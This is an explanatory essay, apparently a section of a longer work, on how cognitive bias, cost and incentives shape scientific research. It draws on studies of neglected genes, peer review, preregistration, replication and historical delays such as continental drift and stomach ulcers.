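*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* reports that the known network of interactions between yeast proteins included 390 genes in 1995. If biologists had found the same interactions in random order, it would have included about 655. They preferred to learn more about familiar genes than to start on new ones. But random order is not necessarily the best order, since understanding one gene well may teach more than knowing a single fact about each of two.

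Human genes provide better evidence on how ease of study affects scientists' choices, because biologists have measured so many of their properties. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product various tissues contain. A statistical model using only these features predicted which genes had more publications, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Adding the research on equivalent genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. Many of the most informative features made a gene easier to study with older methods.

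Early convenience had lasting effects. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015, long after the Human Genome Project had identified the others. Attention partly followed importance. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to tolerate mutations badly or to have a known statistical link to a disease or other trait, but they received about 13 times as much attention.

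Cost does not seem to be the only reason biologists neglect some genes, since many remain unstudied despite better methods. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 per cent of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, although data to guide experiments already existed for 83 per cent of these. They estimated that, at the current rate, biologists would need at least five more decades to study every gene properly. However, they also list practical barriers, including shortages of ready-made laboratory materials, grants that reproduce existing priorities, and the career risk for junior scientists.

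They also cite a study of 250 scientific fields in which attention became fixed on established topics as the number of papers published each year grew. One reason may be that scientists can't read more papers just because more are published. If everyone reads the best-known ones, a growing field may gain few new ideas. Starting with the best-known papers is a sensible way for a scientist to save time, so this crowding does not require bias either.

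### How careful researchers can crowd together

The streetlight effect is named after the story of a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, show that it can arise even among people who make no mistakes.

In their model, researchers choose among projects in two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried, and anyone can choose any of these projects in the second round and receive its full value. One of their examples has five researchers and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average.

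If nobody has any information, the researchers spread out and try all five projects. They have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one worth 15, and each researcher can expect a total of 14.6 over the two rounds.

Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it twice gets 12. A researcher who tries something else while the others choose the known project expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second, the explorer has a 0.2 chance of getting 15 and otherwise returns to the known project for 6, which averages 7.8. The total is 11.4, less than 12, so nobody explores or finds a project worth 15, and true information about a fairly good project has made everyone worse off.

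The researchers could do better by cooperating. If four of them tried the four unknown projects, each explorer would expect 14.9. But each could expect 16.4 by staying with the known project while the other three explored, and staying remains the better choice for each explorer however few are left. Economists call this free-riding. The researchers judge every probability correctly but don't explore, because each would bear all the risk while others shared the benefit.

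Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, who played in groups of five and looked for gems hidden behind five mountains. Showing groups the location of a medium-value gem reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points, their earnings by about 5 per cent and their chance of finding the best gem by 56 per cent. Showing them a low-value gem had no significant effect. Some players may have chosen the visible gem because it caught their attention rather than because they had calculated the odds. The model does not rule this out, since it shows only that the behaviour can occur without such a bias.

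There are real examples in medical genetics. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare disorder of cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Later work concentrated on that gene, and scientists did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, early studies found only weak candidates. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

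To see whether the pattern was general, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied research on thousands of diseases. They classified the best gene found for each disease before 2000 as a weak, medium or strong candidate, using a database score for the strength of the evidence. The abstract of the June 2025 revision of their paper reports that diseases with a medium early candidate were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak ones. The introduction gives an average delay of 2.8 years, about 14 per cent of the average time to a breakthrough. The results section gives smaller figures of 11 percentage points and 1.7 years, with the delay about 8 per cent of the average time.

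Diseases with medium candidates might differ from the others in ways that make breakthroughs rarer. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used the fact that researchers tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have an equivalent, because experiments on mice are cheaper. It is largely luck whether such a gene turns out to be a medium candidate for a particular disease. In diseases where it did, breakthroughs were again rarer and later. The number of new genes explored each year also fell after such a find, by 24 per cent relative to the average.

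The database score depends partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene can become a "breakthrough" partly because many people studied it. A disease with a medium candidate may also have no strong gene to find, although the delays persisted among diseases for which scientists eventually found one. If research effort was fairly steady over time, the delay implies that roughly a tenth of the effort on the affected diseases was wasted. But the proposed cause is free-riding, which removing cognitive biases would not fix.

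Incentives can distort choices in other ways too. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who decide whether to leave their usual work and join a race to solve an important problem. The first to solve it takes the whole prize, and everyone who joins pays a fixed cost. The expected gain from joining is

(prize − cost of neglected work) × own share of the racers' total ability − fixed cost

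In their example, three linguists want to decipher an ancient inscription. Alice has an ability of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize is worth 20, the cost of neglected work is 5 and the fixed cost is 4, so a linguist gains from joining only with more than about 27 per cent of the total ability of those working on the inscription. If Alice and Bob join, Carol's share would be 4 out of 19, or 21 per cent, so she stays out. If she joined, the expected time to a solution would be about a fifth shorter.

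Carol has judged her own prospects correctly, but whether her choice is good for society depends on how much an earlier solution is worth compared with her other work. Bergstrom and colleagues find that such self-interested choices can spread researchers efficiently, as they did with Kitcher's competing chemists, but do not always do so. Scientists usually expect sharing partial results to speed up discovery, but it can also slow it down, because some researchers may take the credit for the easy stages and leave. They would have stayed to the end if only the full solution had counted.

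### Telling bias from cost and incentives

Some experiments measure every gene at once, so their cost does not depend on which genes turn out to matter. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) used such experiments to find where scientists drop obscure genes. They examined 148 studies that had together found changes in the activity of 18,295 genes, only 161 of which were named in the studies' titles and abstracts. Titles and abstracts have room for few names, but the chosen genes were also far better known than the rest. Three other kinds of experiment showed the same pattern, and later papers that cited the studies mostly repeated the selection.

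The cost of the first measurement cannot explain this choice, because the researchers already had the data, but the cost of the next step may partly explain it. Among the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in laboratory work) for studying the gene. They suggest that this may reflect laboratories making tools for the genes they already work on. If so, the supply of tools is partly a result of the earlier concentration of research on those genes.

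A desire for citations does not explain the choice well either. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones, though papers on experiments that measure many genes at once showed no significant difference. However, these figures cover only published papers. Someone who spends two years on an obscure gene and finds nothing may have no paper to cite, so the average reward for choosing such a gene could still be lower. Grants and jobs may also depend more on steady output than on citations.

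The number of earlier papers about the gene was the best predictor among the numerical factors. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, since a well-known name stands out in a list of thousands. But earlier papers also make a result easier to interpret, because a biologist who knows what a gene does can explain why the finding might matter and check whether it makes sense. Preferring familiar genes is a bias only to the extent that the preference is stronger than this advantage justifies.

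Urgency should weaken some incentives to choose safe topics, because a useful result brings more credit than usual. Even so, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported during the pandemic that researchers had passed over human genes which large-scale experiments linked to COVID-19, unless those genes were already well studied. It cautioned that nobody yet knew how important each gene was, and that other teams might already be working on the neglected ones.

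Free-riding should decline when latecomers receive little credit, because copying then brings less reward. In the gem experiment, the effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each gem. Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetics. A medium early candidate reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, and had no significant effect in the quarter with the most. This counts against a shared error as the main cause in genetics, because adding researchers would not have helped if the early candidate had held everyone's attention equally. It does not rule out individual biases, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose attention is elsewhere. The study of 250 fields seems to conflict with this pattern, since it found that larger fields become more fixed in their topics,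 but it measured the growth of the literature and not competition for a single answer.

Expense and difficulty best explain which genes biologists studied first, and they still matter where materials are missing or an idea needs the skills of two fields. Incentives can explain why researchers stay with a familiar subject when they know of good alternatives. Bias is most plausible as an explanation where the alternatives were cheap, visible and at least as good, as with the neglected amines. Even there, the evidence fits several biases, and nobody has measured how much of the concentration on familiar subjects comes from availability bias.

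A randomised trial could measure how much of the neglect of obscure genes comes from researchers not noticing them. Richardson and colleagues have built a program called *find my understudied genes*, which takes a scientist's list of results and shows which of the genes have received little attention and which are practical to study. The trial would give this information to some teams and not to others. If the informed teams chose many more obscure genes, with their budgets and career prospects unchanged, much of the neglect would come from what researchers notice. If they mostly kept to familiar genes, cost and incentives would be the better explanation.

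## Trials of peer review, preregistration and replication

Peer review, preregistration and replication exist partly to catch individual researchers' errors. But reviewers and replicators can be biased too, so these practices can add bias as well as remove it. Researchers have studied both effects by sending altered manuscripts to reviewers, comparing papers written under different rules, and repeating hundreds of published studies.

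### Reviewers who can see the results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, a school that uses rewards to change behaviour. He sent them a report of an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism believed that it does, and most behaviourists denied it. Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. In one version the results supported the behaviourist view. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the results contradicted it. A third version gave no results.

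| Results in the manuscript | Methods rating (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None given | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

The last column concerns an unintended typing error. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and a later table listed 12 children. Only three of the 12 reviewers with welcome results noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome ones. Reviewers without results could not see the table, so they had one fewer clue.

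The typing error was in both versions of the manuscript, so Mahoney's reviewers seem to have checked more carefully when they disliked the conclusion. It can be reasonable to think worse of a study because its result is implausible, as with Koehler's telepathy experiments, but that doesn't excuse missing the error. Mahoney's groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. He also tested only behaviourists, so it is unknown whether their critics would have shown the opposite pattern.

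If Mahoney's rates hold in ordinary peer review, an editor could use the bias by pairing a friendly reviewer with a hostile one. Working independently, the two would have a 79 per cent chance of catching the error between them, compared with 44 per cent for two friendly reviewers. But in a field where everyone agrees, an editor has only friendly reviewers to choose from.

Medical reviewers show a similar preference. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of the same report. One version reported that a treatment worked, and the other reported no difference. Ninety-seven per cent of those who read the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80 per cent for the other version. Reviewers also found more errors in the no-difference version and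 rated its methods lower, although the methods were identical. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later field experiment that found a modest preference for significant results, smaller than in most earlier experiments.

The harm from a biased rejection depends on whether the author resubmits the paper. Suppose bias reduces a sound paper's chance of acceptance at each journal from 40 to 25 per cent. An author who keeps submitting it will need an average of four attempts instead of 2.5, which could delay publication by a year but would not prevent it. If the author gives up, other researchers may repeat the work without knowing that someone has already done it.

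### Reviewing new ideas

Rejection does more damage at the funding stage, before the research has been done. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) cite evidence that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. To test how reviewers treat new ideas, Boudreau and colleagues took over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them out of 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

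A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals received markedly lower ones. Reviewers did not seem to be protecting their own work, since they were not hardest on novel proposals close to their own research. They also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so the penalty, if it is an error, looks like one that reviewers share, and adding more reviewers would not remove it.

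The low scores given to very novel proposals may not reflect a bias. Random assignment made it possible to separate the effects of different reviewers, but the experiment could not vary the novelty of a given proposal. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' publication records and many features of the proposals, yet they accept that very novel research may be less likely to succeed. Even then, low scores could lead to poor funding decisions. Kitcher's chemists did best as a group when some of them worked on the less promising method, and a funder who ranks proposals one at a time by their chance of success will not produce that division of labor.

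Journals seem to favour novel manuscripts. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained the records of more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected ones. They measured a manuscript's novelty by the rarity of the most unusual combinations of journals in its reference list. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent, and journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Much of the advantage came from editors, who were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review.

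Journals also favored conventional manuscripts, those in which most of the references formed familiar combinations. The most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional. A manuscript can be both novel and conventional if it adds one unusual element to a familiar base, and this seems to be the safest kind of originality.

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) offers an explanation for the contrast between funders and journals. Suppose reviewers think a hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, while a researcher with private reasons for optimism puts it at 60 per cent. The reviewers expect that a proposed test of the hypothesis will probably fail. But if the researcher completes the test and finds strong evidence for the hypothesis, the resulting paper changes the reviewers' beliefs more than one that confirms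 what they expected. The same reviewers can therefore reject the proposal and welcome the paper while reasoning soundly both times.

The journal records may still understate resistance to new ideas, because they leave out projects that never received funding and because authors may submit unusual work only when it is especially strong. A paper can also have an unusual reference list without challenging what reviewers believe. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that more novel papers take longer to get through review. Wang and Veugelers found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers tend to appear in less prominent journals and gain recognition later.

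Reviewers do add useful information. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed about 1,000 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good choices, judged by later citations. However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the manuscripts later cited most, 12 of them without peer review. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, reaches a similar view of grant review. In 2009 an economic stimulus allowed the US National Institutes of Health to fund projects it would normally have turned down, and these had less scientific impact on average than the projects it usually chose. Reviewers seem better at judging ordinary work than at recognising exceptional work.

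### Planning before the results are known

A Registered Report removes the temptation that Mahoney's reviewers faced. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain, reviewers first assess the question, methods and analysis plan. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results. A second review checks that the researchers followed the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis found support in 44 per cent of Registered Reports and 96 per cent of ordinary articles. Ordinary articles could hardly succeed so often if they gave a complete and honest record. The expected share of positive results is

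t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

where t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, power is the chance of detecting a true effect, and 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. If power is 80 per cent, which is generous for psychology, a rate of 44 per cent means that about half the hypotheses were true. A rate of 96 per cent is out of reach even if every hypothesis was true.

Negative results are therefore being removed or changed before ordinary articles are published, but not necessarily because of a cognitive bias. Suppose that 44 per cent of ordinary studies also have positive results, and that all of these are published. If only one in 31 negative results were published, 96 per cent of published results would be positive, even if every researcher had analysed the data impartially. Researchers might shelve negative results because they know that journals rarely accept them.

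Selective publication seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. For antidepressants, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98 per cent of positive trials were published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. Publication at those rates would raise the share of positive results only from 44 per cent to about 62 per cent. Researchers probably also turn negative results into positive ones, by trying several analyses or by presenting a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the data. Some do this knowingly, but others may persuade themselves that the analysis that worked was the right one all along, which is confirmation bias.

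The two kinds of article also test different hypotheses. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, and people often repeat a study because they doubt it. Even among the original studies, only half of the Registered Reports had positive results. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched articles by journal, date and, as far as possible, topic and design, and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, 46 per cent of the hypotheses in Registered Reports were fully or partly supported, compared with 78 per cent in ordinary articles, which reduced the gap from 52 points to 32. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between the researchers who choose Registered Reports and those who don't, since the format was not assigned at random.

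Preregistration appears to achieve less without a journal's commitment to publish. Positive results were almost equally common in 193 preregistered psychology studies (69 per cent) and 193 similar studies without preregistration (68 per cent), although the preregistered studies had larger samples. This may be partly because researchers do not keep to their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that more than half of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis and more than half added a new one.

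Large medical trials allow a better test of how researchers choose what to report, because nearly all of them are published. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8 per cent). Researchers had named the main outcome in a public registry before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

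Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. Choosing outcomes after the fact could explain most of the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The figures for deaths are weak evidence that such changes mattered. Significant reductions in total deaths became rarer too, even though investigators cannot easily redefine death. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths found one, compared with at most one of the later 25, but these numbers are too small to settle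 the question. The drop also cannot be used to distinguish the effect of self-deception from that of the ordinary wish for a successful trial, because registration restrains both.

Stricter planning could slow science by discouraging exploration, though the evidence so far is mildly reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less novel or creative. But the raters could not judge any studies that the format discouraged people from attempting.

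### How often findings replicate

The largest recent test of published findings is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replication results for 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 49 per cent of the papers, the replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

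Earlier projects in psychology and biomedicine found much the same. In 2015 Brian Nosek and many colleagues published replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments replicated. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 per cent of 47 biomedical experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

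A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Replication Index's *Replication failures* points out that if half of replications fail, half of the findings could be false, or most could be true and the replications missed many of them. SCORE's replications could have missed many real effects if those effects were much smaller than the original papers reported. The replications typically had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but a study with that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.10.

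Small studies and selective publication alone can produce such exaggeration. If the true correlation is 0.10 and each study tests 60 people, a result reaches significance only when the correlation in the sample exceeds about 0.25. A journal that publishes only significant results will then publish only overestimates, even if every researcher is impartial. Confirmation bias and deliberate manipulation could add to the exaggeration, but how much each contributes cannot be determined from the replication rate.

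The time lost is even harder to estimate. A false result wastes the effort that went into it, and far more if a whole field builds on it, so the loss depends on how scientists respond when a replication fails.

### Whether corrections take hold

McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, asked research psychologists how strongly they believed in certain effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their estimates in the right direction, and by as much as they had predicted. They did not become more critical of a replication when it threatened what they already believed, and those with a personal stake in an effect changed their minds about as much as the others.

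Their beliefs did change less than Bayes' rule would require of someone who fully trusted the replications. They may have underweighted the evidence, as in the earlier calculation where underweighting doubled the number of experiments needed, or they may have reasonably doubted that the replications were good copies of the originals.

Citations change much less after a failed replication. In *Is psychological science self-correcting?* (2022), von Hippel followed 98 of the papers in the 2015 psychology project. Papers that failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 per cent of their citations relative to those that replicated, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12 per cent of citations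 made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

Psychologists change their minds when they are shown a replication, yet most articles that cite the original study don't mention that it failed to replicate. The simplest explanation is that many authors don't know about the replication. If so, the main obstacle to correction is a lack of information, which a journal could easily reduce by attaching a notice to the original paper. Some authors may know about the failure and leave it out because it weakens their argument. The citation may also matter little to the research, as when it only supports a remark in the introduction.

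Adversarial collaboration directly tests scientists who have built a career on a theory, a harder case than McDiarmid's psychologists. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published such a test, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in *Nature* in 2025. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

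Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on an important one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent.

The results did little to change the proponents' minds. Each camp stressed its successful predictions and questioned whether the experiment had fairly tested the ones that failed. Relations between the wider camps worsened for a time. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that after the first results came out in 2023, many researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory unscientific. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* recounts how Christof Koch, a supporter of that theory,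 conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. But the bet was about whether scientists would have found the basis of consciousness in the brain by then, and Koch did not abandon the theory.

Keeping a theory after one mixed experiment does not necessarily show bias. The molecular biologists Dunbar observed were often right to suspect the method first. The collaboration may help the field without converting anyone, because researchers who have not taken sides can now see which predictions failed, and the proponents cannot easily deny having made them. But it took seven years from the first meeting to publication, according to ARC-Cogitate, the consortium behind the test.

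### Poor methods without poor reasoning

Researchers have known since the 1960s that small studies mislead. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how rewards for output can still keep better methods from spreading, even when nobody makes an error of judgement or intends to cheat.

Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a power W and a level of effort e, which stands for care in design, measurement and analysis. Effort reduces the rate of false positives, which is

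W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

but it also takes time. The chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Positive results earn credit, while negative results on new hypotheses go unpublished. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a great deal of credit, with small random changes.

At the start, W is 0.8 and effort, e, is 75, which gives the conventional false positive rate of 5 per cent. A laboratory with these values begins a study in about 62 per cent of rounds and gets a positive result in 12.5 per cent of its studies. It therefore publishes about eight results per 100 rounds, 36 per cent of them false. A laboratory with the minimum effort of 1 begins a study in every round and has a false positive rate of 67 per cent. It publishes 68 results per 100 rounds, 88 per cent of them false. Careless laboratories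 therefore have far more credit and imitators, and effort declines throughout the community.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, with a penalty for a failed replication 100 times as large as the credit for a publication. This slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories were not checked, and these had the most credit and the most imitators.

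The copying in the model is a form of success-biased learning, but it doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. A student may learn careless methods in good faith from a productive supervisor and find work because those methods produce papers. Under the same rewards, the laboratories would decline in the same way even if nobody had any cognitive biases, so none of this waste counts toward the share attributed to bias.

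The model makes the decline seem more certain than it really is. Its employers look only at credit, whereas real ones sometimes read the papers, and journals can change what they reward, as they do with Registered Reports. The model's main prediction does fit the record of statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath collected reviews from six decades of social and behavioural science and found an average power of only 24 per cent for small effects, with no sign of improvement. Ignorance or the cost of larger samples could also explain this.

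### The claim that 85 per cent of research is wasted

Discussions of inefficient science often quote a figure from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), who estimated in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* that 85 per cent of spending on medical research is wasted. The arithmetic is simple. About half of studies never appear in full. About half of those that do have serious design flaws that the researchers could have avoided. About half of the remainder have reports too incomplete or selective to use. The usable share is therefore

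0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

which leaves 87.5 per cent wasted, rounded down to 85.

The multiplication is valid only if the three problems occur independently. If the badly designed studies are mostly the unpublished ones, the losses overlap, and the total loss could be nearer to 50 per cent. The estimate also counts flawed studies as worthless, although they may still contribute to later reviews, and is based mainly on clinical research.

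More importantly, the estimate includes waste from every cause. A company may withhold an unfavourable trial to protect sales. A doctor may leave a study unwritten for lack of time, and a journal with strict word limits may cut the description of a treatment, which others would need in order to use it. Confirmation bias might contribute to poor designs and selective reports, but the estimate does not separate its effect from those of other causes. It also omits research on the wrong questions, where the availability heuristic would probably do the most harm.

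Bias could therefore account for little or much of the same total waste. If removing cognitive biases raised the share of well-designed studies from 50 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, usable research would rise from 12.5 to 15 per cent of the total. The community could then have produced its present output with 17 per cent less work. If the same improvement occurred at all three stages, usable research would rise to 21.6 per cent, and the saving would be 42 per cent. If incentives and lack of time caused all the losses, removing biases would save no work.

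## History: how long science held to errors and passed over ideas

History covers whole scientific communities over many decades, but its best-known cases are a biased sample. Continental drift is famous because geologists rejected it for half a century and it turned out to be right. Few people write books about wrong theories that geologists rejected for just as long, or about new ideas that everyone accepted within a year. If a community waited ten years before accepting any surprising claim, histories would mostly record the true claims it was slow to accept, rather than the false ones it avoided accepting.

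A long delay may also have little to do with anyone's judgement. To check, we can ask when an open-minded scientist, with the instruments of the time, could first have shown that the idea was right. The delay before that date comes mostly from missing data or tools. Bias can explain only the delay after it, and incentives may explain part of that later delay.

### Three famous delays

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and since moved apart. Fossils and rock formations matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic. But Wegener thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), doubts that the missing mechanism was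 the main obstacle, since geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing their cause. She argues that drift also clashed with American geologists' ideas of how to do science properly.

Evidence from the sea floor settled the matter. After the Second World War, ships towing magnetometers found stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained that new rock forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and moves away on both sides. Further surveys supported their explanation by 1966, and most geologists accepted moving continents by about 1970. Nobody could have made these measurements in Wegener's lifetime. Navies paid for many of them because of their interest in submarines, so the measurements would probably not have come much sooner if geologists had been more open to Wegener's idea. But magnetism in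 old rocks on land already pointed to drift in the mid-1950s, so unbiased geologists might have accepted it about ten years sooner, out of a total delay of more than 50 years.

Research on stomach ulcers offers stronger evidence of bias. In 1940 two American doctors, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, reported spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined after surgery. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked at tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none, apparently because he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. His result fitted the common belief that bacteria cannot live in stomach acid, and research on the question nearly stopped. The Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed the bacteria again in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall grew them in a laboratory in 1982. This history later inspired some of Zollman's simulations.

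Barry Marshall drank a culture of Helicobacter pylori in 1984 to prove that the bacteria cause ulcers, and a US government panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994. Much of the decade in between was spent on necessary work, although the popular version is that doctors ignored him. Ulcers heal and come back, so a trial has to follow patients for about a year after treatment. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and others, ulcers returned within a year in 21 per cent of patients whose infection had cleared and 84 per cent of those still infected. Other teams had confirmed the benefit of antibiotics by 1993.

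The avoidable delay came mainly before 1979. Anyone with the silver stain that Freedberg and Barron had used could easily have checked Palmer's result. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, but without a controlled trial. An unbiased community could perhaps have run one in the 1960s and saved 20 years. Drug companies' profits do not explain the delay well, because the very lucrative acid-suppressing drugs arrived only in the late 1970s. A lack of tools explains some of it, since doctors could not easily take fresh samples from the stomach until flexible endoscopes became common.

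The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease remains unsettled. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in 1992 that the disease begins when fragments of a protein, called amyloid, build up in the brain. Strong support comes from families whose mutations increase these fragments and cause the disease early in life. Yet a series of drugs that targeted amyloid failed, and researchers with other theories complained that reviewers who believed in amyloid turned down their grants and papers. In 2022 a large trial of the antibody lecanemab found that it slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale.

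Nobody knows what causes most cases of Alzheimer's, so we can't say when an open-minded field could have found out. Before brain scans for amyloid were in routine use, some trials enrolled patients who turned out not to have it, so supporters of the amyloid hypothesis can blame the failures on tools. Critics can reply that such excuses could protect almost any theory. Fraud probably played some part as well. A much-cited 2006 paper on one form of amyloid contained manipulated images, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024. By Kitcher's arithmetic, a field this large should have divided its effort among several theories even if amyloid was the best one. How much it lost by not doing so depends on whether one of the neglected theories is right.

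### Physicists' errors about their own errors

Some of these problems don't arise with physical constants. Later physicists can measure the same quantity far more precisely and see how wrong the earlier values were, and nobody has to pick out the dramatic cases. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists consistently understated their errors. Of 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7 per cent fell outside ranges that only 2 per cent should have missed. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the median share outside the range was 14 per cent. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when they ask people to give a range for an uncertain quantity.

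One of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's 1912 value was 0.6 per cent off, three times the standard deviation, because he relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. They write that the error came to light 15 years later.

The speed of light shows how a whole field can share such an error. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists the main measurements:

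| Year | Speed of light (km per second) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1947 | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
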